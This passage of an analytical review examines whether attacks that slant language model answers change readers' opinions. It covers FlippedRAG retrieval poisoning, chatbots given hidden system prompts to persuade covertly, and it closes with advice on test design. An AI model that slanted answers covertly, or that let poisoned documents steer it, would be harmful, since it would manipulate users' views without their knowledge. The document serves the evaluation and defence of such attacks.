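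On the other view, a tilted model is already a failure, because people who asked for information got a slant that someone else chose for them. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, draws a distinction that supports this view. Process harm comes from trying to get around a person's ability to reason, while outcome harm occurs only if the person's beliefs or behaviour then change to their detriment. A manipulative answer therefore does process harm even to a reader who ignores it. Not every slanted answer is manipulative in this sense, but a hidden slant comes close, since readers can't allow for a slant they don't know about.

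Scoring answers also has practical advantages. A developer can examine a model's behaviour before release, whereas experiments on people are slow and expensive. Akbulut and colleagues needed 10,101 participants for nine studies. They also consider it indefensible to cause real harm in an experiment, so they used invented investment funds and food supplements. For the same reason, a tester can't try an attack on real voters in the week before an election, when its effect would matter most.

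### FlippedRAG's 54 readers

Chen and colleagues measured FlippedRAG's effect on readers' opinions as well as on the model's answers. Of their 54 participants, 27 used a question-answering service with clean documents, and 27 used it after the attack had altered documents on three topics. Everyone then rated their opinion on each topic from 1 (opposed) to 7 (supportive). The intervals in the table are calculated from the published means and standard deviations.

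| Topic | Target | Mean, clean service | Mean, attacked service | Difference toward target | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetically modified organisms | Support | 4.88 | 5.55 | 0.67 | 0.04 to 1.30 |
| Corporate income tax | Opposition | 3.59 | 2.70 | 0.89 | 0.22 to 1.56 |
| Medical aid in dying | Opposition | 4.70 | 2.66 | 2.04 | 1.08 to 3.00 |

All three differences are statistically significant, though the first only barely is. They average 1.2 points, or 20% of the scale's length, which matches the "20% shift in user cognition" the paper reports. Medical aid in dying accounts for more than half of the combined difference, and the other two topics average 13%.

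The sample suggests that the attack influenced readers, but it is too small to show by how much. With 27 people in each group, a difference has to reach about 0.55 standard deviations to be significant, so a study of this size can detect only large effects and tends to overestimate the ones it detects. The three differences here are 0.58, 0.73 and 1.16 standard deviations. A much larger experiment, described below, found a difference of only 0.36 for a conversation in which a chatbot openly tried to change people's minds.

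Chen and colleagues also asked for opinions only after people had used the service. If the second group was already more opposed to medical aid in dying, the comparison would wrongly attribute that difference to the attack. The researchers report dividing the participants into two groups, but don't say they did so at random. Since the attack flips only about half of a system's answers, results from three chosen topics don't give its average effect on readers.

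### Models that argued and models that didn't

Aldahoul and colleagues ran a much larger experiment and registered their hypotheses in advance. Their 1,523 American participants each considered four policy proposals, on gun control, immigration, policing and taxes. They chose to support or oppose some proposals right away, and discussed others with a model for three minutes before choosing. The researchers gave the model a hidden instruction to argue for one side in some chats, and told it only to stay on topic in others. They had picked the most liberal and most conservative models on each topic, using their scale of voters' survey answers.

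On average, talking to a model made people 3.5 percentage points more likely to take the side of its measured position. (Aldahoul and colleagues cite studies in which campaign advertisements moved vote choice, a different outcome, by 0.7 to 2.3 points.) But this average combines two very different results. Unsteered conversation had an estimated effect of −0.2 points, and the upper end of its confidence interval was about 1.4 points toward the model's side. Instructing a model to argue a side raised the effect by 10.6 points over unsteered conversation. The average therefore depends on how many chats of each kind the study included, and doesn't describe a typical conversation.

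Neither the liberal nor the conservative group differed from the baseline of people who had a balanced chat or none. This is evidence that comparing the unsteered models with each other did not hide a shared push to the left, which one might suspect because most models lean that way.

So a model's measured position didn't predict its influence. Readers may have ignored a slant in the conversation, or there may have been hardly any slant to notice, since models that give liberal survey answers often answer open questions neutrally. The experiment doesn't clearly separate these explanations. As a check on the steering, Aldahoul and colleagues report that 60% of steered conversations and 50% of unsteered ones ended on the model's side. But in a chart they label the same figures as persuasion, so the figures may describe the participants' final choices and not what the models argued.

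The null result applies to models that nobody had attacked. An attack that makes a model argue openly for a policy resembles the steered condition, so it is likely to influence people. An attack that changes only framing and emphasis falls somewhere between the two conditions, and this experiment doesn't show where.

Potter, Lai and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden Persuaders*, did find a shift in opinion without steering the models. They had 695 registered American voters discuss Joe Biden's and Donald Trump's policies with one of three models, all now old, that had not been instructed to persuade. These voters ended up 1.5 to 2.3 points closer to Biden on a 100-point scale than 240 people who only wrote down their political thoughts. But nobody in the comparison group talked to a balanced chatbot, so the models' slant may not have caused the shift.

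The results for each model are also evidence against a simple link between slant and influence. Llama 3 was the most pro-Biden in conversation but had the smallest estimated effect, while GPT-4 was the least pro-Biden and had the largest, though the difference between the two effects is within the margin of error. Among undecided voters, more strongly pro-Biden answers were associated with larger shifts toward Biden. Among Trump supporters there was no clear relationship, and some who complained about the model's left-wing stance supported Trump more strongly afterward. An attack that makes answers more slanted could therefore push some of its intended readers the other way.

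### Subtle slant in ordinary use

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) compared open and hidden persuasion in the same sample. First, 3,160 registered voters spent four weeks getting used to a chatbot built for the study. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had a system prompt instructing it to argue against the user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. Another group used an unmodified chatbot for those eight weeks, then had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

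Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, while the one open conversation moved them by 0.36. In a vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month, these would be shifts of 1 and 21 percentage points.

It would be easy to conclude that subtle slant is harmless, but part of the difference is that the message seldom arrived. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of the treated group's conversations, and 40% of the group never saw a mention, even though the researchers had added news stories and suggested questions to create openings. To estimate the effect on people who did get the message, they divided the effect on everyone by the share whom the instruction had reached:

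effect on those reached = effect on everyone / share reached = 0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07

This is still only about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The mentions were brief, with a median of 54 words per conversation compared with 212 in the open one, and they usually came up while the user was asking about something else. People whose earlier conversations suggested many openings for persuasion had more than twice as many persuasive chats as people with few, but their opinions moved no further.

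An attack like FlippedRAG instead changes the answers people get when they ask about the targeted topic. A side experiment by Velez and colleagues tested something closer to this. Before the main treatment, they paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which either presented social media more positively or gave a balanced account. The positive version moved opinions by 0.168 standard deviations, nearly five times as much as eight weeks of passing mentions. The comparison is rough because the issues differ, but it suggests that a slanted answer has much more influence on someone who has asked about the subject.

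Two other experiments support this reading. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), 1,506 people wrote a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant whose suggestions favoured one side. Their posts and their answers to a later survey shifted toward that side, although the assistant never argued with them.

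The other is *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), in which Fisher, Feng and colleagues assigned 299 Democrats and Republicans to a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5 without telling them it might be biased. In one task, participants divided a city budget and then discussed it with the model. Democrats who got the conservative version cut education by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised veterans' services by 5.5. The three versions used much the same persuasion techniques but framed the budget differently, with the conservative one stressing safety and security. This is good evidence that framing can influence decisions, but 48% of participants asked the model for its opinion on the budget, so it often gave open advice as well.

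In another task, participants asked the models about obscure policies. On policies that liberals usually support, the neutral version moved people to the left, and the liberal version moved them no further. A tester who had scored only the models' answers would have expected a difference, because the neutral version declined to take a position on 76% of the Political Compass statements, while the liberal version took a position on all of them.

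Counting manipulative techniques doesn't reliably predict influence either. Akbulut and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro a hidden goal of winning people over to one side of a policy, and in one condition also told it to use techniques such as appeals to fear or guilt. These techniques appeared in 30.3% of its responses with that instruction and 8.8% without it. Both versions changed more minds than a set of one-sided information cards did, but the researchers found no significant difference between the two versions. A score based on counting techniques would have been more than three times as high for the version told to use them.

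### How long the effect lasts and whether readers notice

Most of these experiments measured opinions immediately after a conversation. Three that went back to their participants found that roughly half of the effect had disappeared within about a month:

- In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), between 36% and 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after one month.
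- In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), which had 5,198 participants, a chatbot arguing in favour of immigration moved opinions by 0.363 scale points at first and 0.206 after five weeks, or 57% of the original effect. Human persuaders did about equally well, with 0.349 and 0.196.
- In the social media test by Velez and colleagues, 60% remained after three weeks.

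A tester who asks for opinions only once, right after the chat, will therefore overstate the lasting effect. Showing people a single attacked answer could understate the attack's effect in conversation. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a static message written by the same model. Repeated exposure could make up for the fading, but the weekly surveys in the eight-week experiment showed no clear sign that the effect built up.

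Readers notice a hidden slant only some of the time. In the experiment by Fisher and colleagues, 54% of those given a biased model recognised the bias, and their opinions shifted about as much as those of the people who didn't. Recognition may still offer some protection, since the sample was small and noticing wasn't randomly assigned. But asking readers whether a model seems slanted can't replace measuring their opinions, because they may see a slant and follow it anyway.

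Being noticed can still hurt the attacker. Users of the stealth chatbot rated it only 0.12 standard deviations more biased than the control group rated theirs, compared with 1.28 for the open conversation. Even so, they were slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. They didn't send noticeably fewer messages during the eight weeks, but the researchers were paying them to use it.

### When answer scores are enough

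A tester needs only answer scores to tell whether someone has tampered with a model, which of two defences works better, or whether an update has moved the model's answers. Velez and colleagues point out that covert persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot says, so outside audits can detect it. Scores are also enough if the objection to an attack is that nobody authorised it or that it made answers false, because neither objection depends on whether readers believed the answers.

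If an attack leaves the model's answers unchanged on everything users ask about, it can't influence users through those answers, so there is no reason to recruit readers to measure their opinions. If the answers do shift, readers' opinions may or may not change as a result.

An experiment on people is worth running when the tester wants to make a claim about people, such as that an attack could swing a referendum. It's also useful when two attacks have similar scores but one produces open arguments and the other changes only the framing, since the scores don't measure which is more dangerous. The tester can run the experiment on one attack of each type and compare the rest by the model's answers. But results from one country may not carry over to another. Akbulut and colleagues found significant differences between India and the United Kingdom or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons.

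A claim about a whole population also has to include how many people the attack reaches:

average effect on all users = share who get a slanted answer × average effect on those users

On Velez and colleagues' platform, only 0.04% of conversations were about abortion and 0.3% about immigration. An attack on a model's abortion answers could therefore strongly influence the people who asked about abortion but barely change the average opinion among all users.

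The experiment should assign people at random to the attacked or unattacked model, let them ask their own questions, and contact them again some weeks later. It usually involves some deception, because telling people about the slant could change how they react to it. Fisher and colleagues chose relatively neutral topics for this reason and explained the bias afterwards. Chen and colleagues let participants see the unattacked answers on request.

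It also needs enough people. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d standard deviations, each group needs about

n = 15.7 × (1 − r²) / d²

participants, where r is the correlation between people's opinions before and after. If the tester asks only afterwards, r counts as zero, and detecting an effect of 0.36 takes about 121 people per group. Asking beforehand as well, with a correlation of 0.8, reduces that to 44. For an effect of 0.168, like the one in the social media test, the tester would need about 200 per group, and for one of 0.034, nearly 4,900.
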